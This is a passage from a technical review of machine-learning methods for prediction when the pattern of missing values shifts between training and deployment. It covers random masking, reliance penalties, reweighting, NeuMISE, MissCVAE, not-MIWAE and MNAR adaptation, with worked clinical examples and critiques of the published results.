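Hiding results moves ill patients into the group without a result, so a gap becomes weaker evidence of health. But the remaining results still come from a group in which ill patients outnumber healthy ones by five to one. If a share m₁ of ill patients and a share m₀ of healthy patients lack the test, and the analyst hides a share r of the results, the presence of a result multiplies the odds of illness by

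(1 − r)(1 − m₁) / ((1 − r)(1 − m₀)) = (1 − m₁) / (1 − m₀).

The masking rate r cancels. Random masking therefore dilutes the evidence in an absent value and leaves the evidence in a present value untouched.

In this example, masking at any rate below 100% changes neither the model's decisions nor its ranking of patients, so accuracy and AUROC at every other hospital stay as bad as before. Only the calibration improves. Hiding half of the results in training reduces the extra squared error from 0.14 to 0.05 where tests are missing at random, and from 0.55 to 0.32 where the pattern reverses. The error stays at 0.07 where everyone gets the test, and rises from zero to 0.05 at the training hospital.

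An analyst who knows why the results are missing can do better by using the label to decide which results to hide. Hiding 80% of the ill patients' results leaves 100 tested patients in each group, and the risks become 80%, 20% and 50%, which are correct for a model that ignores the mask. This discards two thirds of the results, and it works only because testing depended on the diagnosis alone. None of the masking methods below use the label to select what to hide.

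### Masking at varying rates

Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, apply random masking to cancer data. Hospitals sequence different sets of genes, so a model trained on a broad set may have to work with a narrow one. Their model is a transformer that represents each genetic input separately and blocks attention to the missing ones. In every training round, it hides a random number of inputs for each patient i:

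k_i ~ Uniform{0, 1, ..., ⌊f · d⌋},

where d is the number of inputs and f is the largest share it may hide. With 197 inputs and f = 0.5, a patient can lose anything from none to 98 of them, so the model practises on nearly complete records as well as sparse ones.

Yavuz and colleagues trained their models on public records of 420 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and 470 with a type of lung cancer. They tested on other groups of patients, including 102 lung-cancer patients in the United States for whom only 22 of the 197 inputs were available. The table shows the C-index, a version of the c-statistic for survival times, calculated from the averaged predictions of five models. CPTAC is a public research collection.

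| Largest share hidden | Brain, CPTAC | Brain, Germany | Lung, CPTAC | Lung, US (22 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.597 | 0.555 |
| 25% | 0.567 | 0.560 | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.567 | 0.602 | 0.570 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.559 | 0.512 | 0.542 |
| 100% | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.544 | 0.536 |

Masking up to half of the inputs helped in all four groups. In the first three, it probably helped by making the model spread its weight over more inputs. It can't have helped by preparing the model for missing inputs, because those groups had none. Heavier masking worsened performance in the lung cancer group.

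The gains are less certain than they look in the table. Yavuz and colleagues chose 50% as their default because it performed most consistently in this comparison, which includes the test groups. Choosing the rate using the validation data from the training collection would have led to 25% for both cancers, and at that rate masking made the lung-cancer result on CPTAC worse. All the scores are also close to 0.5, the score expected from a random ranking. For the US patients, an ordinary Cox regression (the standard survival model) with the 175 missing inputs replaced by averages also scored 0.570.

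The experiment also doesn't test informative missingness. All 102 US patients lack the same 175 inputs, so the mask can't distinguish between them. In a further test, Yavuz and colleagues added these patients to the training data, and the C-index on CPTAC rose from 0.602 to 0.629. This is a good reason to keep incomplete records. But the mask then shows which group a patient belongs to, and if the groups differ in survival, the model could learn that difference too.

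### Adding conditions on information

Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, combine random masking with conditions on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(U; V) = H(V) − H(V | U),

where H measures uncertainty. Let X̃ be a training record with its real gaps, X̃′ the same record after extra masking, and f the model. Lee and colleagues want f(X̃) to keep all the information that X̃ has about the label, and f(X̃′) to keep all that X̃′ has. They also want the two predictions to have nothing in common except what they reveal about the label.

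Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, so the training loss uses three substitutes:

L = L₁ + 15 · L₂ + 15 · L₃.

L₁ is the usual prediction error on the record with its real gaps, and L₂ is the error after hiding a further 20% of the inputs. L₃ penalises the model if its prediction from X̃′ differs from the label it predicts from X̃, but only when it is at least 95% confident in that label.

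They tested the method on ten public data sets with artificial gaps. In the MNAR version, the chance that some inputs were missing depended on both observed and missing inputs. The table compares the method's average AUROC in that version with those of two boosted-tree programs.

| Missing in training | Missing in use | MIRRAMS | CatBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.919 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
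| None | 30% | 0.879 | 0.830 | 0.752 |
| 30% | None | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.889 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.874 | 0.858 | 0.856 |

The advantage is largest when the training data are complete and the new data have missing values, which is where random masking should work best. When the training data have missing values and the new data have none, the advantage over CatBoost shrinks to less than 0.01. XGBoost did slightly better in one of the MAR settings, with 15% missing in the training data and none in the new data.

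Lee and colleagues state that the method needs no assumption about the missingness mechanism, arguing that extra masking produces every pattern of gaps that could occur in the target. However, training on all the possible records does not ensure that the predicted risks are correct in the target. In the hospital example, records with a positive result occur in both places, but their risk is 95% in one and 80% in the other. The first condition works against robustness here because it rewards the model for keeping all the information about the label in the incomplete record, including information from the mask. The experiments do not show this problem because they changed only the share of missing values, and missingness never depended directly on the label.

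### Reweighting the training records

StableMiss, the method in *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift*, assumes that data are MCAR or MAR. Under this assumption, the best prediction for each mask stays the same when the mask distribution shifts, but it is hard to learn for masks that are rare in training. To address this, StableMiss uses one network to turn the mask into weights and another that uses those weights to predict from the observed inputs.

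A simple case shows why the weights must depend on the mask. Suppose that Y = α₁X₁ + α₂X₂ and that X₁ and X₂ are always equal. When both are present, the weight on X₁ should be α₁. When X₂ is missing, X₁ has to stand in for it, so its weight should be

α₁ + α₂M₂.

If X₁ and X₂ are usually missing together in training, few records contain X₁ without X₂, so the network has few examples from which to learn the second term. StableMiss therefore weights each record to minimize correlations among the entries of the mask, among the inputs and, under MAR, between the inputs and the mask. A penalty keeps a few records from receiving most of the weight.

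Zhu and Jiang, in *STABLEMISS+*, point out that removing the correlations among the inputs is a mistake. A model needs the link between age and cholesterol to predict well without a cholesterol value, and a missingness shift doesn't change that link. They prove that under MCAR or MAR, weights of the form

w = p̃(M₁) · ... · p̃(M_d) / P(M | X_obs)

leave the distribution of the inputs intact while making the mask independent of them. Here p̃ can be any chosen probability for each entry of the mask. This is a form of inverse probability weighting. In practice, they learn the weights from the data instead of calculating them from the formula.

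Both methods were tested on simulated data with MAR gaps, after training with about 50% of the values missing. The table gives the root mean squared error of the best possible predictor and how much higher each method's error was.

| Missing in use | Best possible | NeuMiss | StableMiss | StableMiss+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 905 | +714 | +431 | +409 |
| 50% | 1,324 | +293 | +283 | +278 |
| 90% | 1,706 | +680 | +468 | +455 |

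The three methods perform almost equally when the missing rate stays the same, but the performance of the reweighted ones drops much less when it changes. The reweighted methods also did best on a year of traffic speeds from 1,343 roads in Chengdu, China, where the share of missing values fell from 37% in the first half to 23% in the second. The error was 11.8 km/h for StableMiss and 10.6 for StableMiss+, compared with 14.0 for the best competitor. This is a rare test with a natural change in missingness, although the error is measured only on speeds that the sensors recorded.

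Other published results compare StableMiss with seven methods on house prices and on images of handwritten digits. For all seven, the excess error on house prices is about 1.08 times that on the images at every missing rate. Independent experiments on such different data would be very unlikely to produce a constant ratio, so these comparisons should carry little weight until someone reproduces them.

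Neither paper tests its method under MNAR. Both methods would probably fail there for the same reason other kinds of reweighting do. The weights depend only on the observed inputs and the mask, so they can't change the risk associated with a given record.

### Penalising reliance on missing values

A model can also learn to avoid inputs that are likely to be missing. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, define the reliance of a model h on a record x as

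ρ(h, x) = 1 if computing h(x) requires at least one missing value, and 0 otherwise.

The model's overall reliance, ρ(h), is the share of records for which this happens. Training then minimises

expected prediction error + α · ρ(h),

where a larger α makes the model avoid missing values more strictly.

The method depends on the type of model. A linear model uses the same inputs for everyone, so Stempfle and colleagues penalize each coefficient in proportion to how often its input is missing. A decision tree can use different inputs for different records, so the penalty on a possible split grows with the number of training records at that point that lack the input. In boosted trees, a record adds no second penalty if an earlier tree already used the same missing input for it.

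Stempfle and colleagues give the example of a tree that predicts cognitive impairment. An ordinary tree starts with a brain scan, which 77% of the patients don't have, so its reliance is 0.77. The alternative starts with a cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients who did badly on it, all of whom had a scan. Its reliance is zero, and its AUROC is 0.73 instead of 0.74. This works because doctors order scans by a rule the tree can imitate. If values are missing completely at random and independently of one another, there is no such rule, and they prove that reliance then can't fall below the missing rate of any input the model always uses.

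They tested the method on six data sets. They chose the α that gave the lowest reliance while keeping at least 95% of the best AUROC in cross-validation. The table averages the results for four of the data sets, which cover dementia, credit risk, life expectancy and high blood pressure.

| Model | Reliance, ordinary | Reliance, with penalty | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
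| Linear | 75.7% | 9.7% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Single tree | 9.0% | 4.5% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 78.6% | 8.4% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Boosted trees | 70.5% | 6.1% | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Reliance fell by 60 to 70 percentage points for three of the four types of model, while their average AUROC fell by at most about 0.02. AUROC fell further in some cases, such as by 0.036 for the linear model on the dementia data. Reliance changed most in the blood-pressure data, where it fell from 100% to 0.4% for the linear model. That survey measured blood pressure with different equipment in different years, so the model could use different near-duplicate variables.

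Low reliance gives clear but limited protection. If a prediction doesn't use a missing value, it stays the same when someone later fills that value in. But the model may still depend on values that used to be present. If the clinic stops scanning patients with poor test results, the tree will have no scan for the patients whose predictions depend on one. The tree also learned how scans relate to outcomes only from patients whom doctors chose to scan, so the presence of a scan can lead to wrong predictions, as it can in a network that skips absent inputs.

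Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge that a change in missingness may harm their models, and leave it to future work. They tested MNAR data by deleting the lowest and highest quarters of values from some inputs in breast-cancer records. The linear model's AUROC was slightly lower than under MAR at the same reliance. But they deleted values by the same rule in training and testing, so the test didn't show what happens when missingness changes.

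### Changing where a network writes its estimates

NeuMiss and NeuMISE share information between masks in almost the same way, but they behave very differently when the number of gaps changes. Both build on a formula for inputs with a multivariate normal distribution. If μ contains the averages and Σ the covariances, the expected missing values are

E[X_mis | X_obs] = μ_mis + Σ_mis,obs · Σ_obs⁻¹ · (X_obs − μ_obs).

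The matrix Σ_obs contains the covariances among the observed inputs, so it differs for every mask. Inverting it separately for each of the 2^d masks is impractical. NeuMiss instead approximates the inverse through repeated multiplication and uses the same learned matrix W for every mask.

Let z be the record after subtracting the averages and putting zeros in the gaps, and let ⊙ mean multiplication entry by entry. Each layer then updates the numbers h as follows:

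NeuMiss: h_new = (W h_old) ⊙ (1 − M) + z

NeuMISE: h_new = (W h_old) ⊙ M + z

The only difference in this step is that NeuMiss multiplies by 1 − M, so it updates only the observed inputs, while NeuMISE multiplies by M, so it updates only the missing ones. Suppose a patient's age is two units above average and the cholesterol value is missing. If W passes half of the age value on to cholesterol, NeuMISE turns (2, 0) into (2, 1), keeping the true age and estimating the missing cholesterol. NeuMiss leaves cholesterol at zero and changes the number for age, perhaps to 2.6.

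The difference matters most for complete records. NeuMISE passes them on unchanged, but NeuMiss still transforms every number in them. With 50 inputs, each missing independently half of the time, a complete record practically never occurs among 100,000 training examples, so NeuMiss is not trained on the transformation it applies to complete records.

*Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, which introduced NeuMISE, compared the two networks and several imputation methods in simulations with 50 correlated inputs and a nonlinear outcome. The models trained on 100,000 samples with 50% of the values missing, and the test samples had 25% or none missing.

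Without a shift, nearly all the methods came close to the best possible predictor. When the missing rate fell to 25%, NeuMISE stayed closest to it. On complete data, NeuMISE had the lowest error under every missingness mechanism that depended only on the inputs, beating multiple imputation. NeuMiss had been one of the best methods while the missingness stayed the same, but on complete data it repeatedly did worse than always predicting the average.

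In the MNAR simulations, where the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, the ideal source predictor lost little performance, and almost none when the inputs were strongly correlated. Strong correlations let a model estimate a missing value from the others, so the mask adds little. The shift was also mild in one respect, because the missing rate changed but missingness still depended on each input's own value. Learned models lost more than the ideal predictor, and imputation with missing indicators did particularly badly when the inputs were weakly correlated.

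When missingness instead depended on the label, imputation with indicators and NeuMiss predicted better from half of the inputs than the true outcome function could from all 50, because the mask revealed part of the label. After the shift, they often did worse than always predicting the average. NeuMISE relied less on the mask and was more robust, but it still predicted badly after the shift. Multiple imputation that used the label in training, and an imputation method based on an autoencoder, did worst without a shift but performed about the same after it.

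NeuMISE was also less robust in the opposite direction, when the share of missing values rose from 25% to 50%, where imputation worked better. In a further test with real inputs from 1995 American birth records and a simulated outcome, the methods differed little, but imputation with indicators was the least robust to the shift, unlike in the fully simulated data. The change of masking therefore solves a specific problem, NeuMiss's poor handling of nearly complete records, but does not stop a network from learning to predict the label from which values are missing.

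### Compressing the mask

Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, accept that the mask is useful but try to limit how closely a network can fit it. In their model, MissCVAE, one encoder compresses the mask into a short list of numbers, h_m. A second encoder combines the observed inputs with h_m to produce another list, h_x. A survival network then uses both lists to predict how a patient's risk develops over time.

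All the parts train together to maximise

Training maximizes 10 · (fit to survival times) + 0.1 · (reconstruction of the observed inputs and the mask) − 0.1 · (deviation of h_x and h_m from a standard normal distribution).

The last term limits how much detail the lists can hold, so similar masks tend to get similar representations. The limit is fairly loose because its weight is a hundredth of the weight on survival. Hong and colleagues found that good performance required a high weight on survival.

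The researchers tested the model on simulated MNAR data with 50,000 patients. Two hidden variables, health and lifestyle, influenced the 20 inputs, the survival times and which values were missing in 15 of the inputs. The simulation provided the true risks, so the researchers could measure the average squared difference between the predicted and true risk curves. The second column of the table shows results on masks that were absent from the training data, and the third shows results after training on data with a different missingness mechanism.

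| Method | Same missingness | Unseen masks | Changed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing indicators | 0.158 | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Regression imputation | 0.167 | 0.231 | 0.166 |
| Multiple imputation without the outcome | 0.206 | 0.256 | 0.202 |
| MissCVAE | 0.158 | 0.196 | 0.163 |
| MissCVAE, h_m withheld from the survival network | 0.159 | 0.207 | 0.165 |

MissCVAE performed as well as the model with indicators while the mechanism stayed the same, and its performance fell less when the mechanism changed. Its advantage was clearest on unseen masks. The differences under the changed mechanism are small, and its lead over regression imputation is within the variation between the five simulation runs. The change was also mild, since even the model with indicators still did better than multiple imputation. Withholding h_m from the survival network didn't make the predictions more robust, probably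 because h_x still contains information from h_m.

Hong and colleagues also trained on the records of general practices in London and tested on practices in North East England. For chronic kidney disease, MissCVAE fitted the survival times better than the other methods but ranked patients no better (its concordance was 0.761, against 0.762 for the best of the others). For deaths from any cause, it ranked patients slightly worse than a model with missingness indicators (0.700 against 0.706), and for cardiovascular disease all the methods had a concordance close to 0.57. The patients in the two regions differ in more than which values are missing, so these results can't show how well the model handles a missingness shift alone.

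MissCVAE makes no assumption about the missingness mechanism, but it estimates the survival probability given the observed inputs and the mask. If what a missing value indicates changes, that probability changes too. Compression can reduce the resulting error but can't correct it.

### Pretrained tabular models

TabPFN, a transformer, is the best-known pretrained model for tables. As *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) describes, its developers train it to predict held-out examples in a data set from the remaining ones. To use it on a new data set, an analyst supplies a table of labelled examples together with the new cases, and the model predicts the new cases' labels without further training.

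Published work from 2025 and 2026 seems to contain no test of such a model in which inputs are missing for different reasons in the labelled examples and the new cases, though one may exist. The closest studies address other questions:

- *TabPFN* (2025), an explanation of the model for statisticians, found that it sometimes beats specialised methods under covariate shift. This is mildly encouraging for ignorable missingness shifts, which become covariate shifts if the model receives the mask. It provides no evidence about MNAR.
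- *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (2026) compared 50 combinations of predictors and missing-data methods, including several based on TabPFN, on data sets with gaps. Its own variant of TabPFN ranked first, but the comparison did not vary the mechanism between training and testing. Its separate MNAR experiment measures the accuracy of the filled-in values.
- *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* introduces a benchmark of 42 data sets with 11 patterns of missing values, nine of them MNAR. It too is designed for imputation.
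- *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) reports results under "MNAR covariate shift", but there the bias apparently lies in which people enter the training data. On a data set about incomes, TabPFN's accuracy was 0.81 after training on the selected data and 0.86 after training on unbiased data. A random forest had the same two scores.

There is no obvious reason why pretraining would prevent the problem. TabPFN learns the relation between inputs and labels from the examples it receives, and if untested patients are healthy in those examples, a good prediction for a new untested patient is "healthy". According to Lee and colleagues, the original 2022 version replaces missing values with zeros, which is a problem when zero is also a real measurement. However, the analyst can replace the labelled examples without retraining the model, so a hospital that has changed its testing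 rules could supply recent patients instead of old ones once it knows enough of their outcomes.

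## Modelling the missingness mechanism and adapting to a new setting

Instead of hiding the mask from a model, an analyst can try to explain it. Someone who knows why values are missing in the training data can often work out how the complete inputs relate to the label, and then combine that relation with the mechanism at a new hospital:

P(y | x_obs, m) ∝ Σ p(x_obs, x_mis, y) · q(m | x_obs, x_mis, y), summed over x_mis.

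The first factor is the complete-data distribution, which a missingness shift leaves alone. The second is the mechanism in the target.

In the earlier example where 60% of heavy patients and 20% of the others refuse to be weighed, the records of 1,000 patients look like this:

| | Ill | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as heavy | 60 | 140 |
| Recorded as not heavy | 40 | 360 |
| No weight | 100 | 300 |

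An analyst who knew the refusal rates could correct for the selection, but in practice these rates are unknown. The 200 patients recorded as heavy are 40% of all heavy patients, so there must be 500 heavy patients in total. The other 400 patients with a recorded weight are 80% of their group, so that group also has 500. With these totals and the risks in the complete records, the analyst could work out the right prediction for a hospital where weights are missing only because the scale is broken on some days.

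### Learning the data and the mechanism together

Under MNAR, the analyst has to fit two models at once, one for the complete data and one for the mechanism:

p(x, m) = p_θ(x) · p_φ(m | x).

Ipsen, Mattei and Frellsen (2020), in *not-MIWAE*, use neural networks for this. Their model assumes that a short list of hidden numbers z generates each record. A network called the decoder turns z into a distribution for every input, and the inputs are independent of one another once z is known. A second network, the missingness model, takes the complete record and gives the probability that each value is missing. The probability of what the analyst actually sees is then

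p(x_obs, m) = ∫∫ p_φ(m | x_obs, x_mis) · p_θ(x_obs | z) · p_θ(x_mis | z) · p(z) dz dx_mis.

This integral is too hard to compute, so the method approximates it with random draws. A third network, the encoder, reads the observed values, with zeros in the gaps, and proposes likely values of z through a distribution r(z | x_obs). For each of K proposals, the decoder draws values for the missing inputs, and the draw receives the weight

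w_k = p_φ(m | x_obs, x_mis,k) · p_θ(x_obs | z_k) · p(z_k) / r(z_k | x_obs).

Training maximises the expected value of log((w_1 + ... + w_K) / K). This expected value is never greater than the true log-likelihood, and under mild conditions it approaches it as K grows.

The first factor in the weight distinguishes not-MIWAE from its predecessor MIWAE, which assumes MAR and leaves it out. Suppose a patient's cholesterol is missing and the draws 4 and 7 are equally plausible given everything else. MIWAE would average them and estimate 5.5. If not-MIWAE's missingness model has learned that doctors skip the test for 80% of patients with a value of 4 and 20% of those with a value of 7, its weighted average is 4.6.

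The missingness model can be a general network, or the analyst can build in an assumption. The usual one is self-censoring, where the chance that a value is missing depends only on that value:

P(M_j = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·x_j + b))).

Training then has to find only a and b for each input. An analyst who knows that high values go missing more often can also fix the sign of a.

Ipsen and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps on six public data sets. In half of the input variables, they deleted every value above the average. The table gives the root mean squared error of the filled-in values.

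| Method | Banknotes | Concrete | Red wine | White wine | Yeast | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the observed values | 1.73 | 1.85 | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| MIWAE (assumes MAR) | 1.19 | 1.66 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 1.72 | 1.20 |
| not-MIWAE, no assumption about the mechanism | 0.80 | 2.63 | 1.30 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| not-MIWAE, self-censoring | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
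| not-MIWAE, self-censoring in a known direction | 0.74 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 0.76 |

The model beat MIWAE on every data set when it was given the right assumption about the missingness mechanism. Without such an assumption, it did worse on the concrete data than filling in the average. Assuming self-censoring without a known direction also failed on the banknote data, probably because the model sometimes learned the mechanism the wrong way round. When both versions assumed self-censoring in the known direction, a simpler one with a linear decoder did better than the flexible one on four of the six data sets. Combining a flexible model of the data with a flexible model of the mechanism allows too many explanations for the same missing values.

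The most realistic test used song ratings from Yahoo's internet radio service. People mostly rate songs they chose to hear, so ratings are missing for reasons related to the ratings themselves. But 5,400 of the 15,400 users also rated ten songs picked at random. Ipsen and colleagues trained on the self-selected ratings and tested on the random ones, so the missingness mechanism changed naturally between training and testing. The mean squared error was 0.94 for not-MIWAE and 2.06 for MIWAE. The best competitor reached 0.96, but it needed some of the random ratings for training. The error of not-MIWAE rose to 1.29 when it treated the ratings as five categories instead of numbers.

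These experiments evaluate the filled-in values and do not test prediction of a separate label. Lim and colleagues developed a similar model, NIMIWAE, for electronic health records.

### Different explanations for the same records

More data cannot always settle which mechanism is at work. In the scale example, the records could have arisen in at least two ways:

| | Patients refuse because of their weight | Staff weigh patients according to illness |
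|---|---|---|
| Share without a weight | 60% of heavy patients, 20% of others | 50% of ill patients, 37.5% of well ones |
| Heavy patients per 1,000 | 500 | 344 |
| Risk if heavy | 30% | 35% |
| Risk if not heavy | 10% | 12% |

In the second case, 120 of the heavy patients are ill and 224 are well, while 80 of the other patients are ill and 576 are well. Removing half of the ill patients' weights and 37.5% of the well patients' weights gives exactly the six numbers in the first table. Even a million records would fit both explanations equally well. Statisticians call the complete-data distribution non-identifiable because different distributions lead to the same observed data.

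Every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart that fits equally well, according to the title of a 2008 paper by Molenberghs and colleagues, which Ipsen and colleagues cite. A good fit is therefore no evidence that not-MIWAE has found the right mechanism. Stokes and colleagues add that nobody has shown not-MIWAE to be identifiable. They describe a related model, GINA, whose developers proved it identifiable, but only under restrictions on how the hidden variables are distributed.

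### What extra assumptions buy

Missingness graphs make such assumptions explicit, with a node for each variable and each missing indicator, and arrows for direct causes. The graph for the first explanation has an arrow from weight to its missing indicator, and the graph for the second has one from illness to that indicator. An analyst who can rule out one of the arrows can often recover the complete data.

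If illness affects who gets weighed only through weight, and being weighed doesn't affect illness, the complete records give the correct risks of illness, 30% for heavy patients and 10% for the others. The patients without a recorded weight have a risk of 25%, so three-quarters of them must be heavy. This calculation recovers the figure of 500 heavy patients without using the refusal rates.

The arrow from a variable to its own missingness indicator is the most troublesome. Stokes and colleagues write that such self-censored data are identifiable only under parametric assumptions, which fix the mathematical form of a distribution. This is slightly too strong, since the labels were enough in the example, where weight had only two values. But if weight is measured in kilograms, the single figure of 25% cannot determine the whole distribution of missing weights, and the analyst has to assume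 its shape or use further variables.

Suen and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Multivariate Missingness with Tree Graphs and Conjugate Odds*, use a different kind of graph, in which the nodes are masks. The complete record is the root of a tree. Every other mask gets one parent, which must have all the values that the mask has and at least one more. The assumption is that, given the values both have in common, the missing values follow the same distribution as in the parent:

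p(x_mis | x_obs, mask) = p(x_mis | x_obs, parent mask).

Suppose some patients have only their age on file. If the parent of their mask is the complete record, the analyst estimates both blood pressure and cholesterol from patients of the same age with complete records. If the parent is the mask with age and blood pressure, the analyst estimates blood pressure from patients of the same age who lack only cholesterol, and then estimates cholesterol from patients with complete records and the same age and blood pressure. The second choice of parent is more plausible if patients with few measurements tend to resemble one another. In a study with repeated visits, for instance, people who never came may be most like those who came once.

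Each tree identifies the full distribution of the data and the masks. It also makes the computation manageable, because the odds of a mask relative to a complete record are a product of factors along the path from the root, and each factor depends only on recorded values. If complete records follow a multivariate normal distribution and logistic regression describes these odds, records with any other mask also follow a normal distribution, but with shifted means.

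But the observed data cannot reject any of the trees. There are 189 possible trees for three inputs and about 4 × 10^20 for five. Suen and Chen suggest choosing a tree by subject knowledge, by a fixed ordering of the masks or by similarity between the observed values.

Trees also exclude some plausible mechanisms. If weight is the only incomplete input, there is just one tree, and under it unrecorded weights are distributed like recorded ones among patients with the same illness status. This is MAR given the label, so the result is always the second explanation in the table, even if heavy patients actually avoid the scale.

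### Correcting for unmarked gaps

In one case, an analyst can adapt a model to a new setting without knowing how much data is missing in either setting. Zhou and colleagues studied records in which missing values look like zeros, as with the vaccinations given outside the hospital. They assume that each input j is missing completely at random, at a rate m_j in the source and m′_j in the target.

If a share a_j of the true values is nonzero, the share of nonzero values on record is (1 − m_j) · a_j in the source and (1 − m′_j) · a_j in the target. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown a_j:

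c_j = (1 − m′_j) / (1 − m_j) = nonzero share in the target / nonzero share in the source.

The analyst can count both shares, and no labels from the target are necessary.

In the earlier vaccination example, 400 of 1,000 source patients had a vaccination on file, and 8 of them had severe disease. Another 24 severe cases occurred among the other 600, a risk of 4%. After the hospital changed its intake form, 800 of 1,000 patients had a vaccination on file, so c = 2. The number of severe cases among patients with a recorded vaccination therefore also doubles, to 16. The other 16 of the 32 cases must belong to the 200 patients without a recorded vaccination, which gives them a risk of 8%. This is correct, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing that half of the old records were missing.

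For a linear model with several inputs, the same reasoning gives the best weights in the target:

β = E_target[X̃ᵀX̃]⁻¹ · (c ⊙ E_source[X̃ᵀY]),

where X̃ is a row of recorded inputs with zeros in the gaps. The first part comes from unlabelled target data. The second takes the relation between each input and the label in the source and rescales it by c_j. (The published formula has 1 − c in place of c, which must be a misprint, because without a shift it would set every weight to zero.)

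Zhou and colleagues also propose a method for any type of model. If an input is missing more often in the target, the analyst hides a further share 1 − c_j of its recorded values in the source and trains on the result. This produces labelled data with the target's distribution, but only if no input is missing less often in the target, since the analyst can't restore values missing from the source. When some inputs are missing more often in the target and others less often, the researchers hide values only in the first group and leave the rest unchanged.

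They tested both corrections on their two artificial examples, with redundant and confounded features, and on inputs from three public data sets, to which they added artificial gaps and labels. The table shows the linear models' squared error in the target setting as a share of the label's variance. The missing rates could go up or down.

| Data | No correction | Formula | Extra hiding | Trained on target labels |
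|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant features | 1.259 | 0.186 | 0.473 | 0.178 |
| Confounded features | 1.103 | 0.209 | 0.492 | 0.206 |
| Incomes | 0.380 | 0.363 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| Bank customers | 0.480 | 0.442 | 0.459 | 0.433 |
| Thyroid records | 0.320 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.251 |

The formula nearly matched a model trained on target labels in four of the five rows, but there was much less error to correct outside the two examples built to show the danger. Extra hiding worked very well when every input was missing more often in the target, and it also helped neural networks in that case. With mixed rates, it made boosted trees slightly worse on all three public data sets.

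The corrections made predictions worse on real records. Zhou and colleagues predicted death within 48 hours for about 5,700 intensive-care patients at two hospitals, training on one hospital and testing on the other. The uncorrected model reached AUROCs of 0.593 and 0.576 in the two directions. The formula lowered them to 0.540 and 0.556, and hiding extra values lowered them to 0.555 and 0.511. The method treats every difference in recorded values as a difference in record-keeping, so if one hospital has more patients with a condition, the correction will attribute the extra cases to better records. The hospitals also probably did not lose values at random.

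### Adaptation under MNAR

Stokes and colleagues address the harder case in which the gaps are marked but values are MNAR in both the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data. They assume that the label depends on the complete inputs and the mask in the same way in both. Reweighting alone fails here, so they first fill the gaps in each data set separately, using a method meant for MNAR data. They then use a classifier to estimate how typical each completed source record is of the target data, and give the more typical records more weight when training the outcome model.

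Their theorem shows that the error remaining with unlimited data comes only from records with missing values, and that it disappears if the imputed values converge to the true ones and the expected label varies continuously with the inputs. They therefore describe the shift as reducible to an imputation problem.

The condition is strong because it requires the actual cholesterol of each untested patient, and a correct distribution is not enough. Even unlimited data on other people would not reveal one person's cholesterol exactly. In the paper's simulations, even the best possible imputation has an error of 1 because of random noise. The theorem is better read as a reason to want accurate imputed values than as a guarantee that a method can achieve them.

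The simulations covered about 120,000 artificial data sets with three inputs, two of them incomplete and self-censored. Bayesian models that described the inputs, the mask and the outcome together made the best predictions, but they also used the target's outcomes, which are unavailable when a model is deployed. Without those outcomes, the same models did worse than every other group of methods. Chained-equation imputation did almost as well as the best models, although most versions of it assume MAR. Imputation errors in the source data mattered at least as much as those in the target data, because errors in the source data distort what the outcome model learns.

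Stokes and colleagues then applied the procedure to the intensive-care records from the American South and Northeast, with 39,433 and 8,158 patients. The paper is inconsistent about which region supplied the training data. In general, the neural-network methods, including not-MIWAE and GINA, predicted deaths best and filling in averages did worst, but no method beat the averages by much. One of the successful networks assumes MAR, so the gains are not evidence that modelling the mechanism helped.

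Two features of these records make them poorly suited to the method. The classifier could tell the regions apart almost perfectly, which means few source patients resembled target patients and the reweighted model had to rely on those few. Training a separate outcome model in each region also reduced the error considerably. This suggests that patients with the same inputs have different risks in the two regions, contrary to the method's main assumption.

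### Weighting by the chance of being recorded

The inverse probability weighting that Choi and colleagues used to judge the value of X-rays corrects for missing values without filling any gaps.

Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, apply a version of this to imputation. An imputation model learns from patients whose value is present, but the analyst needs it for patients whose value is absent. Under MAR this is a covariate shift inside a single data set, and the right weight is

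w = P(missing | x_obs) / P(present | x_obs).

If doctors test 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones, the weights are 0.25 and 4. With 1,000 patients in each age group, the 800 tested older patients represent the 200 untested ones, and the 200 tested younger patients represent the 800 untested ones.

The method goes through the incomplete inputs one at a time, as chained-equation imputation does. For each input, a logistic regression estimates the weights, and a second model learns from the weighted records to predict the missing values. The method caps extreme weights because a few unusual patients could otherwise dominate the fit.

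Shannon and colleagues tested it on eight data sets with artificial MAR gaps, which they filled in using linear models, random forests and neural networks. On average, the weights reduced the root mean squared error by 3% and the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of filled-in and true values by 7%. The error fell in 20 of the 24 combinations of data set and model.

The gains were smaller for the flexible models. The paper proves that if a model can represent the true relation between the inputs, the weighted and unweighted versions have the same best solution. Weights help a straight line that cannot fit all patients well, because they determine which patients it fits best. When Shannon and colleagues used the completed data for a classification task, boosted trees did about equally well with weighted imputation, unweighted imputation and no imputation at all.

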